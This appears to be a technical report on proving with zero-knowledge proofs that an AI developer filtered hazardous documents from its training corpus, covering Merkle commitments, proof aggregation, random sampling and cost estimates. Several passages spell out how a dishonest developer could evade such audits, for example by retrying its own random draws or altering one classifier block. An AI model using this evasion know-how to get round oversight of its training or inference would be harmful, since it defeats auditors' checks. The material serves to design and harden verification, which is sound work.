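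Many of Ethereum's provers relied on unproven mathematical conjectures about how hard their proofs are to forge, and in 2025 researchers disproved some of those conjectures. Kadianakis writes that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80, which makes a forgery about a million times easier. Sable's figure of 2^-103 rests on proven bounds, except for one step where Solberg combines several theorems in a way that he hasn't seen published. Kadianakis also worries about recursion, since each team joins its circuits in its own way, "with lots of glue in between". The Ethereum Foundation gave the teams until the end of 2026 to produce a formal argument that their recursion is sound.

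### Bad leaves, lost work and many machines

If one leaf proof is invalid, an honest developer can't complete the merge above it, and so can't make the final proof. Akgül and colleagues' system stops merging as soon as any step breaks a rule. The simplest precaution is to check each leaf before merging it. Checking 12.5 million Sable proofs at about 20 seconds each would take about 70,000 core-hours. At four cents per core-hour, that is about $2,800, which is small compared with the cost of proving.

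If a bad leaf turns up late, the developer has to redo only that leaf and the merges above it. Replacing P5 in the earlier example means redoing three merges and keeping the other four merges. In a tree that merges 12.5 million leaves in pairs, replacing a leaf means redoing 24 merges.

Folding makes a false claim harder to find. The claim invalidates every running total that includes it, but nobody notices until the final check fails, and the failure doesn't show which claim was false. If the developer kept the intermediate totals, it can check the two halves of the tree, then the two halves of whichever one fails, and so on. If it folded the claims in a chain and saved no intermediate totals, it would have to start again.

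Keeping all 12.5 million leaf proofs after merging would take about 1.8 petabytes of storage, at Sable's size of 135 mebibytes each. A developer who deletes them along the way needs very little space, but if someone later finds a flaw in the merging circuit, the developer has to prove the whole corpus again instead of just redoing the merges. The developer would also have to make a new proof for anyone who asks about a particular document, though that takes only a few seconds of GPU time.

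The work divides well among many machines, but when Akgül and colleagues used more than four GPUs on one tree, moving data to them became the bottleneck. A developer could instead give each group of four GPUs its own subtree of 10,000 leaves. A tree of 10^9 leaves would have 100,000 such subtrees, which 250 groups could merge in about 58 hours at the reported speed. A slow machine delays only the merges above it. In a simulation of training spread over many users' devices, Akgül and colleagues had each device merge its own proofs in groups of eight before sending them on, which cut the total time by 17% to 24%.

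The developer could hire outside operators to do the merging, because a dishonest operator can't make the final proof accept a false leaf. At worst, the operator returns an invalid proof and wastes time. But operators see the proofs they merge, so these would then have to be zero-knowledge. With Sable's present proofs, an operator who merged 19,000 leaves could work out the classifier's weights.

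## A statement about a whole dataset: ZKAudit

Merging can reduce millions of proofs to one, but unless the merges include the right checks, a developer could combine twelve million valid proofs and leave out the one batch it doesn't want to score. The nearest precedent for proving a claim about an entire dataset is ZKAudit, which Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) describe in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. With ZKAudit, a developer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves the answer to a question about them, such as whether the dataset contains a certain copyrighted picture. The auditor learns the answer without seeing the data or the weights.

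### How ZKAudit works

1. The developer commits to each training example separately, sorts the commitments and publishes them.
2. It takes the order of training from public randomness, because a developer who chose the order could use it to plant hidden behaviour in the model.
3. It trains the model, proves each training step, and publishes the proofs with a commitment to the final weights.
4. An auditor names a function of the data and the weights. The developer computes it and publishes the result, with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

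A filter can be added to this scheme as another function, which takes the corpus and a classifier and returns the Merkle root of the retained corpus and the number of documents kept. The developer can prove this function's output without proving the training steps. Proving the training steps would also show that the model learned only from the retained corpus, but those proofs are far too slow for a large language model.

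The auditor should ask the question only after the developer has published its commitments. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes an attack on model certificates and shows that the attack fails if the auditor draws the test data after the developer has committed to the model.

### The audits and their costs

| Audit | What the developer proves | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
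| Censorship, rough | where an item ranks, to within 5 percentage points | 600 samples from MovieLens | $0.42 |
| Censorship, finer | the same, to within 1 point | 14,979 samples from MovieLens | $10.59 |
| Copyright | no training image resembles a protected one | 1,020 pictures of flowers | $108 |
| Counterfactual | how recommendations change if the training inputs change | MovieLens, with the model trained twice | $8,456 |

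These are early results at small scale. MovieLens holds 900,188 film ratings, and the recommender system trained on it has about a million parameters. The image models belong to the MobileNet family, which was designed for phones, and the largest image dataset has 15,557 pictures of skin diseases. Proving a training step on one image took between 26 and 328 seconds. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues carried out whole training runs but only estimated the cost of proving them.

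The copyright audit is the closest to a filter, because it runs a network on every item and compares the result with a threshold. It cost about 10 cents per image, or five minutes on a rented server. At that price a billion items would cost $106 million, and the reference classifier does over a thousand times as much arithmetic per document as a MobileNet does per image. With FlashProve, proving the reference classifier's run is estimated to cost at most about a tenth of a cent per document. A developer would therefore use ZKAudit's form of claim with a different proof system.

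ZKAudit also leaves other proofs to establish whether the input data is genuine and whether the developer correctly converted it into the form the model reads. For a text filter, that conversion includes splitting the text into tokens.

### What has followed

Most later systems prove something narrower. zkLLMPoT leaves out the training corpus. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) ties a language model's answers to a dataset signed by an authority such as a hospital, without proving each training step. Its proofs cover where the data came from but not what it contains.

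*ZK-Value* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a corpus-wide claim. In its setting, several providers sell training data, and an operator divides the buyer's payment according to how useful each provider's data is. The providers and the buyer commit to their datasets. The operator then scores every training example and makes one proof that all the scores are correct. Each provider sees only the scores of its own examples. On 12 datasets, proofs took seconds to minutes to make and under 4.6 seconds to check. Much of the speed comes from a scoring rule designed to be easy to prove, which groups similar examples instead of comparing every pair. The developer of a hazard filter has less freedom to choose a classifier that is easy to prove, because it may miss more hazards.

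Outside machine learning, cryptocurrency exchanges already prove statements about whole datasets. An exchange commits to its customers' balances in a Merkle tree, then proves that they add up to a stated total and that none is negative. *PoRv2* (Obici, 2025) describes a system that does this for 750,000 customers in eight minutes on a laptop. It puts 512 customers in each proof and merges the proofs eight at a time, and the final proof is under 500 kilobytes. At the same rate, a billion customers would take the laptop about a week. This estimate covers only the bookkeeping, because an account is much smaller than a document and needs no neural network.

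### Eight documents, two of them flagged

Suppose a corpus has eight documents, the threshold is 50, and the classifier flags d3 and d6. The leaf h1 is the hash of d1 and a random string, and the leaves h2 to h8 are formed the same way from d2 to d8.

| Document | d1 | d2 | d3 | d4 | d5 | d6 | d7 | d8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 12 | 7 | 81 | 30 | 44 | 66 | 3 | 19 |
| Leaf in the corpus tree | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | h5 | h6 | h7 | h8 |
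| Leaf in the retained tree | h1 | h2 | blank | h4 | h5 | blank | h7 | h8 |

1. The developer publishes the root of the corpus tree, a commitment to the classifier, and the threshold.
2. It makes a proof for d1 to d4. Inside the proof, it hashes each hidden document to get its leaf and runs the classifier on the same document. If the score is below 50, it copies the leaf to the retained tree, and otherwise it writes a blank. It then hashes the four leaves of each tree into a small root. The proof states the two small roots, the number of documents (4) and the number kept (3).
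3. It does the same for d5 to d8, again keeping three of four.
4. It merges the two proofs. The merge checks that both used the same classifier and threshold, hashes the two corpus roots together, does the same with the two retained roots, and adds the counts. The result is eight documents, six of them kept.
5. The verifier checks the final proof and compares its corpus root with the published one.

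Comparing the roots prevents the developer from skipping a document. If the developer scored d2 twice to avoid scoring d3, the third leaf would be h2 instead of h3, and the final root wouldn't match.

Alternatively, each proof could open its documents from the published root. Each opening would then be valid by itself, so eight proofs could cover position 2 twice and skip position 3 without anyone noticing. To prevent this, each proof would have to state the range of positions it covers, and the merges would have to check that each range starts where the previous one ends. The openings would also take 30 hashes per document. *Reckle Trees* (Papamanthou, Srinivasan et al.) points out that any change to the data would then invalidate all the proofs, because it changes the root. Building the tree from the bottom up avoids these problems.

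A developer could still cheat if the tree hashes leaves and inner nodes in the same way. A 32-byte document with its 32-byte random string is as long as two hashes, so the developer could present the node above d3 and d4 as a single short document whose text is h3 and whose random string is h4. The classifier would pass h3 because it is gibberish, and neither d3 nor d4 would get a score. Adding one label to the input of every leaf hash and a different label to the input of every inner hash prevents this.

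The values that all the proofs share also need checking. Hacken's *Binance PoS tech assesment* (2023), a security review of one exchange's system, found that the exchange could change an asset's price in a single batch of customers. A developer could similarly use a lenient threshold for one batch if the merges didn't compare thresholds. Hacken also found a total that could overflow. In Sable's arithmetic, a counter returns to zero at about 2.1 billion, so it can count a billion documents but not their 10^12 tokens. The proof would have to split a token count into several smaller numbers.

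Each batch covers neighbouring leaves, so a developer who wants the documents in a batch to be of similar length has to sort the corpus by length before building the tree. A document's position then reveals its approximate length.

### From text to tokens

The hash and the classifier must be run on the same document. If the tree holds tokens, the prover can use one set of hidden token numbers for both. For example, if a token's number is 1,045, the hash equations split it into the bytes 4 and 21 (4 × 256 + 21 = 1,045), and the classifier equations use the same number to look up the token's row in the classifier's first table of weights.

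If the tree holds text, the prover also has to show that the tokens spell that text, which means looking up each token in a table of spellings. But several token sequences can spell the same text. A tokenizer might turn "toxin" into one token even though "tox" and "in" are also tokens. A classifier that has rarely seen the word split that way may give the document a lower score, so a dishonest developer could try odd splits until a hazardous document passes. The same trick would work if the tree held tokens.

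The proof must therefore show that the split is the one the tokenizer would have made. The most common type of tokenizer builds tokens by repeatedly joining neighbouring pieces. For this type, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) shows that the whole sequence is correct if every pair of neighbouring tokens is what the tokenizer would produce from that pair's text. The proof can therefore check one pair at a time, which takes 999 checks for a document of 1,000 tokens. A table of all allowed pairs could have billions of rows, so the prover would probably have to check each pair against the tokenizer's joining rules instead. Many tokenizers first cut the text at spaces and punctuation, which requires a further check.

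Scaling down Sable's figures for Qwen2.5-32B gives roughly 1.6 million lookups per token for the classifier. Even a hundred more per token for tokenization would increase that by less than 0.01%.

### The commitment to the retained documents

Replacing flagged leaves with blanks keeps the two trees aligned, so each proof can build its part of both. But if every blank is the same, opening one document can reveal its neighbour's verdict. To open d4, the developer has to show the leaf for d3, and a blank there means the classifier flagged d3. Random blanks wouldn't be enough, because anyone who saw d4 opened in both trees could compare the two leaves for d3, which would match only if the classifier had passed it.

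A second layer of hashing solves this. For each kept document, the developer hashes its corpus leaf with a new random string and puts the result in the retained tree. For each flagged document, the developer instead hashes 32 zero bytes with a new random string. Nobody can tell the two kinds of leaf apart without the random strings, and the extra hash takes only one block per document.

The training program can skip the blanks. If it needs a list without gaps, a running count gives each kept document its new position. For example, d4 is the third document kept, so it moves to position 3. The prover can use the same sums of fractions that it uses for lookups to show that the kept leaves and their new positions match the shorter tree. The shorter tree is harder to update than the version with blanks, because the random number in those sums has to depend on both roots, so any later change to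 the corpus would mean recomputing the sums for every document.

### What the hashing costs

The reference corpus is 4 terabytes, or 62.5 billion blocks of 64 bytes. At Solberg's figure of 2.8 microseconds per block, this takes 175,000 seconds, or about 49 GPU-hours, and costs about $150. It adds less than 0.1% to even the lower estimate of 64,000 GPU-hours for proving the classifier with FlashProve.

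This estimate covers only the text. The random strings, the steps in which BLAKE3 joins the pieces of a long text, and the two trees add six or seven blocks per document, which raises the total to about 54 GPU-hours. If the developer instead added documents to the tree one at a time and proved each change of the root, as Binance does with its customers, the tree alone would need about 60 hashes per document, or another 47 GPU-hours.

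The estimate also leaves out the tokenization checks, the random terms that would hide the documents, and the final opening of the commitments to the hidden values. Solberg's timings for the hashing circuit exclude this opening because all the blocks share it. Excluding it is unlikely to matter much, since hashing a document adds about 340,000 numbers to the witness while the classifier adds roughly 1.3 billion.

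If an auditor later asks a different question about the same documents, the developer has to prove the hashing again. Repeated audits would take less computation with a hash function designed for proofs. Papamanthou and colleagues show how to prove that two trees with different hash functions hold the same leaves, so the developer could publish a BLAKE3 root and use a tree built with the proof-friendly hash for the audits.

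### What the verifier learns

| | Aggregate statement | Separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of documents and removal rate | yes, from one proof | yes, after checking all 10^9 proofs |
| Which positions the developer removed | no | yes |
| Verdict on one document | two openings of about 1 kilobyte each | a proof of perhaps 0.5 to 7 megabytes |

The last row shows that an aggregate proof can also settle questions about a single document, which seemed to be the main advantage of separate proofs. Suppose a biologist has a copy of d3 and wants to know whether the developer kept it. The developer opens position 3 in both trees. The corpus tree shows a document that matches her copy, and the retained tree shows a blank. The aggregate proof guarantees that every document below the threshold has its leaf in the retained tree and every other document has a blank, so she needs no separate proof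 about the classifier.

It is harder to show that a document is absent, because it could be anywhere in the corpus tree. The developer would need a second tree, ordered by fingerprint. *PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) proved absence for a training set of 50,000 small images. With one common hash function, it took 147 hashes to show that ten images were absent and 2,530 to show that ten others were present. These counts fit a tree in which an item's hash determines its place, so that an absent item's path soon reaches an empty branch. Even with a second tree, the developer could only rule out exact copies, because changing one character changes the fingerprint.

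A removal rate alone can be misleading. The aggregate statement doesn't require the documents to be different, so a developer could add a million copies of one hazardous page to make the filter look strict. Rates for each source would be more informative. Akgül and colleagues include each example's source and licence in its leaf and prove limits on how many examples of each kind a training run uses. A developer could use the same counters to report how much the filter removed from scientific papers and how much from ordinary web pages.

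Repeated statements can also leak verdicts. If the developer adds one document and the totals go from six kept out of eight to six kept out of nine, the classifier must have flagged the new one. The developer should therefore publish updates only for large groups of documents. ZKAudit has the same weakness, because an auditor who may ask for any function of the data can ask for the data itself, or get close to it through many small questions. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect developers to refuse such requests.

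Obici warns that an exchange can leave customers out of the tree, and relies on customers to check that they are in it. An exchange that omits customers commits fraud by hiding debts, whereas leaving a hazardous document out of a corpus does no harm unless the developer trains on it anyway. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes attacks in which the developer forges the committed dataset, and relies on trusted sources or additional proofs to show that the data is authentic. For example, a web archive could sign the root of each crawl and the developer could prove that its corpus contains the whole crawl, which would make the removal rate meaningful.

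### When the corpus or the classifier changes

If the developer adds three documents to the eight, it can keep the tree of eight, make a tree of two from d9 and d10, leave d11 by itself, and then join these three parts. *Latus Incentive Scheme* (2021) uses this structure, called a Merkle mountain range, for trees of proofs. The old proof stays valid, and the developer has to prove only the new documents and a few merges. A billion documents form 13 complete trees, so the developer can delete every proof except the 13 at their roots and still extend the corpus. Adding 50 million pages would take about 5% of the original proving time, or 3,200 to 20,500 GPU-hours.

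Deleting a document, for instance after a copyright complaint, doesn't require running the classifier again. The developer replaces the document's leaf in the retained tree with a blank and proves that nothing else changed, which takes about 60 hashes. *zkStruDul* (2025) describes this kind of proof, which shows that the trees under two roots differ at one leaf and that the change follows a stated rule. Here the rule would let a document become a blank but not the reverse.

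Replacing a document's text takes more work because the new text needs a score. The developer has to prove the affected batch again and redo every merge above it. Papamanthou and colleagues store a proof at each node of the tree so that they only have to redo this path. An update took them about 17 seconds, and the final proof stayed at 112 kilobytes. However, this method requires the developer to keep all the batch proofs.

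The developer can avoid proving the whole corpus again for a new threshold if the original proof also produces a tree of hidden scores. The developer later opens each score inside a new proof, compares it with the new threshold and rebuilds the retained tree. This takes about five hashes per document, or four GPU-hours for the reference corpus. The extra tree is well worth having if regulators might tighten the threshold after a model's release.

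Nothing comparable works for a new classifier, because every score can change. But the corpus root stays the same, so the verifier can see that both classifiers ran on the same documents. If the new classifier is meant only to catch hazards that the old one missed, the developer can keep the old proof and run the new classifier on just the retained documents, though this saves only 5% of the work if the old filter removed 5% of the corpus. A developer that expects to retrain its classifier every few months should budget for the full proving cost each time.

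## Proving a random sample instead of every document

Full coverage means running the classifier inside a proof for every document, and doing it again whenever the classifier changes. Proving a random sample takes far less work. The developer commits to its verdict on every document, as before, but proves only a randomly selected subset. If the developer kept documents that the classifier would have flagged, the sample may include one of them, and the developer won't be able to prove its wrong verdict on that document.

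### How large the sample has to be

1. The developer publishes the roots of the corpus tree and the retained tree, the commitment to the classifier, and the threshold. It proves nothing yet, so this step takes only ordinary hashing.
2. A random draw picks n positions between 1 and 10^9.
3. For each position, the developer proves that the retained tree records the verdict that the classifier gives on that document.
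4. The verifier accepts only if she gets a valid proof for every position.

Suppose the developer wrongly passed m of the N documents, a fraction f = m/N. One draw misses all of them with probability 1 − f. The draws are independent, so n draws all miss with probability (1 − f)^n, and the chance of catching at least one wrong verdict is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If the developer wrongly passed a fraction f of the documents, a random sample of n documents misses all of them with probability (1 − f)^n. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, that probability has to be 0.05. When f is small, this gives n ≈ ln(20)/f, or about 3/f. If the developer wrongly passed 10,000 documents out of a billion, f is 10^-5 and the sample needs about 300,000 documents. If it wrongly passed 100, the sample needs about 30 million.

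The formula assumes the same document can be drawn twice, which makes little difference unless the sample is a large fraction of the corpus. Without repeats, the chance of missing all m documents is about (1 − n/N)^m. For a single document this is 1 − n/N, so a 95% chance of finding it requires proofs for 95% of the corpus, or 950 million documents.

| Documents wrongly passed | Sample for a 95% chance | Share of the corpus | GPU-hours, at the rates estimated for FlashProve |
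|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.0003% | 0.2 to 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 0.03% | 19 to 123 |
| 100 | 30 million | 3% | 1,900 to 12,300 |
| 1 | 950 million | 95% | 61,000 to 390,000 |

Proving that the classifier was run on a random sample of 300,000 documents would take less than the 400 GPU-hours needed to run it on the whole corpus. The sample also needs only one FlashProve commitment instead of 61. But if a developer wrongly passed only 100 documents, a sample of this size would miss all of them 97% of the time.

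### Who makes the draw, and when

If the developer knew in advance which positions would be sampled, it could give honest verdicts for those documents and pass all the others. The sample therefore has to be chosen after the developer publishes its roots, as the test data is in the audits of Liang and colleagues.

The developer must not control the draw either. If it derived the draw by hashing its own messages, as provers usually do with challenges, it could retry in private until the sample missed every bad document. A sample of 300,000 documents has a 5% chance of missing all 10,000 bad ones, so this would take about 20 tries on average. For each try, the developer would change one document's random string, which changes the root and therefore the draw. This takes a few dozen hashes and a quick check of the new positions.

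A much larger sample would make retrying impractical. Song sets a suitable standard for FlashProve-Next, which is that a cheat should succeed with probability at most 2^-40 even after 2^64 tries. Each draw must then have at most a 2^-104 chance of missing every bad document. If 10,000 documents were bad, the developer would have to prove about 7.2 million documents, 24 times as many as with an outside draw. If only 100 were bad, it would have to prove about half the corpus.

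Getting the randomness from someone else takes less work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the auditor choose a secret random seed before training and publish a commitment to it. After the trainer has fixed its commitments and the auditor has signed them, the auditor reveals the seed, and a public rule turns it into the positions to check. The auditor's commitment hides the seed from the trainer until then and prevents the auditor from changing it.

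Anyone else who relies on the result has to trust that the auditor didn't leak the seed. A public beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable random numbers at set times, avoids this. Two rival governments could instead each commit to a seed and add the seeds together. The draw is fair as long as one of them keeps its seed secret.

The verifier must also refuse to draw a second sample. Otherwise, a developer could lose a file on purpose whenever the first sample included a bad document. Under the rules Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, a missing or late proof counts as a failure. An honest developer therefore has to keep every document and every random string until the audit is over, which requires only about 4 terabytes of storage for the reference corpus.

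Under this rule, an honest developer can fail if it hasn't already discarded the documents its integer classifier can't score. If these were one in a million, a sample of 300,000 documents would include at least one of them 26% of the time, and the developer would fail.

### Sampling a training run

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a plan for verifying the training of frontier models that relies on sampling. Their auditor checks a few randomly chosen training steps, and only some of the numbers within each step. They call the result "detection-grade". If 1% of the steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000, she has about a 0.00004 probability of missing every false one. But if only one of 100,000 steps is false, checking 1,000 gives her a 1% chance of picking it.

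The plan includes claims about data, such as a limit on the share of the dataset that a public classifier flags. The trainer opens randomly chosen documents, proves the classifier's result on each, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the share in the whole dataset. This inequality says that a sample of n documents underestimates a share by more than ε with probability at most

e^(−2nε²).

Under Hoeffding's inequality, the trainer needs 14,979 documents to estimate a share to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, the same number as in ZKAudit's finer censorship audit. The inequality works well for a removal rate but badly for rare hazards. To show that fewer than one retained document in 100,000 is hazardous, the trainer would need 15 billion draws, fifteen times the size of the reference corpus. With the formula for catching at least one bad document, the trainer needs only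 300,000 draws, provided that all of them pass.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the overhead for the trainer at 2% to 10%, but they measured only the part that comes from forcing the hardware to add numbers in a fixed order, so that a rerun would give identical results. When they trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 GPUs, this slowed training by 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192.

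The figure of 2% to 10% comes from applying these measurements to a model with 405 billion parameters and includes 0.5% to 1.5% for hashing intermediate results. The hashing estimate assumes better code than the team's current method, which has an overhead of 1.6% to 3.3%. Large training runs often split each matrix product across several GPUs. The settings that fixed the order of addition reduced bandwidth for the resulting traffic between GPUs by 64% to 89%. The team expects that custom software could avoid most of this loss.

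All the proof times and costs are estimates. The team assumes that each multiplication and addition takes 90 equations, within a range of 50 to 150, and that one GPU can prove a million equations a second, a rate it concedes may be optimistic. On those assumptions, proving one full training step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, and a mix of about 10,600 mostly small checks would cost $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget.

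The forecast of a working proof of concept in 36 months depends on progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the part of training that computes how to change each weight, in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. Nobody has done this even for a model with a million parameters, and the team would have to redesign the protocol if they hit a fundamental obstacle.

They describe the overhead of enforcing claims as negligible. That is true of a counter that adds up computing power, but not of a filter. The reference classifier does 4 × 10^11 multiplications on a 1,000-token document. Proving all of them, at 90 equations per multiplication, would take about 10,000 GPU-hours, more than the team allows for a sampled proof of a whole training step. FlashProve's estimated time is about a second. A developer who adopted the team's plan would need a far smaller classifier,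 or an integer classifier with a different proof system for the data claims.

The plan is more useful for checking that the developer trained on the committed corpus. If the developer used ten times as much data as it committed to, 90% of the training inputs would be uncommitted text, and two random checks would expose it with 99% probability. Small additions are much harder to find. If the developer added 10,000 documents to a billion, the auditor would need about 460,000 checks for the same chance of detection.

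### Sampling within one run of the model

FlashProve-Next, which Song published in November 2026, samples parts of a single run. The provider runs its model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and records the inputs and outputs of each block, which is roughly one matrix product or one attention step. After the provider commits to these records, a random draw selects the blocks to prove. For each selected block, the proof recomputes the output from the recorded inputs and checks that its difference from the recorded output is small enough to be rounding error. Because each check covers only one block, rounding errors don't build up through the network. In tests on five models, none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks failed the check.

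The draw favours blocks that take more computation. By default it makes 105 selections from each of three pools: the computation on the prompt, the computation on the reply, and the choice of output tokens. This guarantees that less than half of each pool is wrong. Song warns that this threshold lets a provider skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response.

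The guarantee doesn't rule out a pool that is 49% wrong, but a provider with such a pool would almost never pass. The probability that all 105 selections miss the wrong part is 0.51^105, which is less than one in 10^30. But if only 10% is wrong, about one draw in 64,000 misses it, and a provider that derives the draw from its own hashes can easily try that many times. A developer can lower the threshold to 10%, but the proof then needs 2,073 selections instead of 315 and takes about 6.6 times as long.

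Song chose the default to catch providers who cheat to save money. A provider that substitutes a smaller model or reduces the precision of the weights gets most blocks wrong, but an early version nearly missed one shortcut. In a test that skipped every other layer and recorded zeros for the skipped layers, almost every block passed, because zero times any weight is zero. The shortcut saved 38% of the computation, but only 0.01% counted as wrong. Song now counts a block as wrong if any block it depends on, up to three levels back, is wrong.

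A developer that wants to keep a hazardous document can run the whole classifier honestly and then alter the output of one block so that the score falls below the threshold. If this block and the ones that depend on it make up 4% of the computation, 105 random selections would all miss them 1.4% of the time. A developer making its own draw would need about 70 tries to get a draw that misses them. Song's goals explicitly exclude small tampering by a provider that has done the full computation. For a filter, it's therefore better to sample whole documents and prove every step of the classifier on each one.

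Sampling blocks isn't yet faster than a complete proof. For a model with 600 million parameters and a text of 152 tokens, a proof with 315 selections took 3,878 seconds on a consumer graphics card and was 150 megabytes in size. A newer version, with an outside seed and 153 selections, took 450 seconds and about 8 megabytes, but Song hasn't yet shown that it is zero-knowledge. A complete FlashProve proof of the reference classifier on 1,000 tokens would take an estimated 1.5 seconds at most, though on a faster GPU.

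### Whether a few missed documents matter

A random sample of 300,000 documents can easily miss a thousand hazardous ones, but a filter honestly run on every document misses many more. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist missed 2% of the hazard-related documents in a test set. Their pipeline would flag 9.4 million documents in the reference corpus at a threshold of 0.5. If that is how many hazard-related documents the corpus has, a blocklist with the same error rate would miss about 190,000 of them. A larger sample therefore adds little protection against accidental gaps in coverage until the filter improves.

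Their fine-tuning tests also suggest that 10,000 documents might do little harm, since the filtered models withstood thirty times as much text. However, larger models may learn more from each document. The tests also added the text after the main training run, whereas documents that a filter misses are scattered throughout it.

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of errors by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels before training models of up to 521 million parameters. When the error rate was low, a small increase made filtering much less effective, but further increases mattered less and less. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, so the experiment doesn't cover errors as rare as 10,000 documents in 9.4 million. They also found that a stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it also removes more harmless text.

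Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, learned basic French from short phrases quoted in those pages. They warn that sufficiently large models might likewise acquire dangerous capabilities from the few samples that a filter misses. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training that suppresses medical knowledge, doesn't resolve this question, because its experiments didn't vary the quality of the classifier.

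According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours, and researchers don't yet fully understand how training data produces capabilities. A sample is therefore better evidence that a model has seen little virology than that it has never seen a particular recipe.

The experiments also provide little evidence about a developer who cheats on purpose. Accidental misses include both useful and useless documents, whereas a cheating developer can keep the hundred most useful ones. The verifier would need to sample about 30 million documents to have a good chance of catching this, and no experiment has established how much a large model would learn from those hundred.

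### Drawing more often from risky documents

Some documents can be sampled at a higher rate than others. In the reference corpus, the blocklist sends 84.2 million documents to the classifier. If all 10,000 wrongly passed documents are among these, a sample of about 25,000 from this group has a 95% chance of including at least one, whereas a sample from the whole corpus would need 300,000 documents for the same chance.

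This assumes that the developer sorted the documents honestly. A dishonest developer would put the hazardous ones in the other group, from which the verifier draws nothing. To guard against this, the verifier could split her draws equally between the groups. She would then need about 50,000 draws in total if the hazardous documents are in the smaller group, and about 550,000 if they are all in the larger one. A developer who expects the split can therefore make her need almost twice as many draws as she would with a simple random sample.

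Weighting by the classifier's score has the same weakness. If the developer commits to every score, the verifier can draw more often from documents just below the threshold, which helps find rounding mistakes. But a dishonest developer would commit to a very low score for each document it wanted to protect. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat weighted sampling as an addition that needs further assumptions. Song fixes the weights in the model's commitment so that the provider can't choose them for each response.

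The weights should therefore come from information the developer can't change. An archive of scientific papers could sign a label for each document stating which journal it came from, and the developer could include the label in the leaf. Suppose biology journals supplied 10 million of the billion documents, and half the draws went to them. If the developer had wrongly passed 100 of these papers, the verifier would need about 600,000 draws to find one, instead of 30 million. The developer could still copy the papers' text into unlabelled documents, and the verifier would then need about 60 million draws to find one of 100 such copies.

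## What the cases cost on the same corpus

Most of the computation goes into proving the classifier's arithmetic on each document covered, whether a developer makes separate proofs, one aggregate proof or proofs for a sample. The published proving speeds are for language models with billions of parameters, so they must be converted to a rate that applies to a model of any size.

### Rates per parameter and token

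Solberg divides each system's proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. FlashProve, for example, took 223 seconds to prove 24 requests of 1,024 tokens, and Llama 4 Maverick uses 16.15 billion parameters per token. The rate is

223 s / (24 × 1,024 × 16.15 × 10^9) = 0.56 picoseconds,

where a picosecond is a trillionth of a second. The reference corpus has 10^12 tokens and its classifier has 400 million parameters, so at this rate the proof takes 2.24 × 10^8 seconds, or about 62,000 GPU-hours. (The earlier figure of 64,000 was for documents of 1,024 tokens.)

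| System | Model in the test | Picoseconds per parameter and token | GPU-hours for the reference corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2-13B | 30.2 | 3.4 million |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48 to 0.75 | 53,000 to 83,000 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.56 | 62,000 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 0.61 | 68,000 |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.4 to 6.3 | 370,000 to 700,000 |

The rates for mixtures of experts count only the parameters that each token uses. Xia and colleagues report that the prover from Attestable, a startup, handles 53 tokens a second on one H100. That figure comes from the company's blog, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks alpha results. Still, three teams with different designs have reached nearly the same rate for large models, so about 0.6 picoseconds is probably a fair figure for 2026 GPUs.

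This is about fifty times faster than zkLLM. Part of the gain comes from hardware, since Solberg's card has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100 used to test zkLLM. The newer systems also calculate with smaller numbers. Sable's prime has 31 bits and FlashProve's has 64, while zkLLM's has about 256, so a GPU has to split every zkLLM multiplication into many smaller ones.

### Whether the rates hold for a small classifier

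Deep Ignorance uses a small encoder as its classifier, and none of the fast systems has a published proving time for one. ZKTorch proved BERT, a small encoder, but only on a single token and far too slowly to help estimate the fast systems' times.

In the last row of the table, Sable took 6 to 11 times as long per active parameter on Qwen3-30B-A3B as FlashProve did on Maverick. Solberg explains this partly by attention and the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights, neither of which takes less work when a token uses only a few experts.

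His lookup counts allow a rough breakdown. The proof for Qwen3-30B-A3B needs over four times as many lookups per active parameter and token as the proof for Qwen2.5-32B, and with one sequence in the proof, each lookup takes about twice as long. The extra lookups are probably needed because the model is narrower and so has more intermediate values per weight. The reference classifier is narrower still, so it would also need extra lookups, but it has no unused experts and should avoid most of the extra time per lookup.

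The classifier needs roughly 1.64 million lookups per token, a sixteenth as many as Qwen2.5-32B. Sable's total proving time on that larger model was 0.59 to 0.86 nanoseconds per lookup. At those speeds, the reference corpus would take 270,000 to 390,000 GPU-hours. The earlier estimate for FlashProve with a sixfold smaller witness was 410,000. The two estimates are close but not independent, because both depend on the assumption that intermediate values shrink much more slowly than the number of weights.

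Xia and colleagues list times for DeepProve, a system that runs on ordinary processors. It took 0.34 to 0.47 seconds per token for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and 0.69 to 0.94 seconds for Gemma 3, which has 270 million. Time grew almost in proportion to size, and the smaller model was not obviously slower for its size. But both models are too small to show whether this holds between 400 million and 32 billion parameters.

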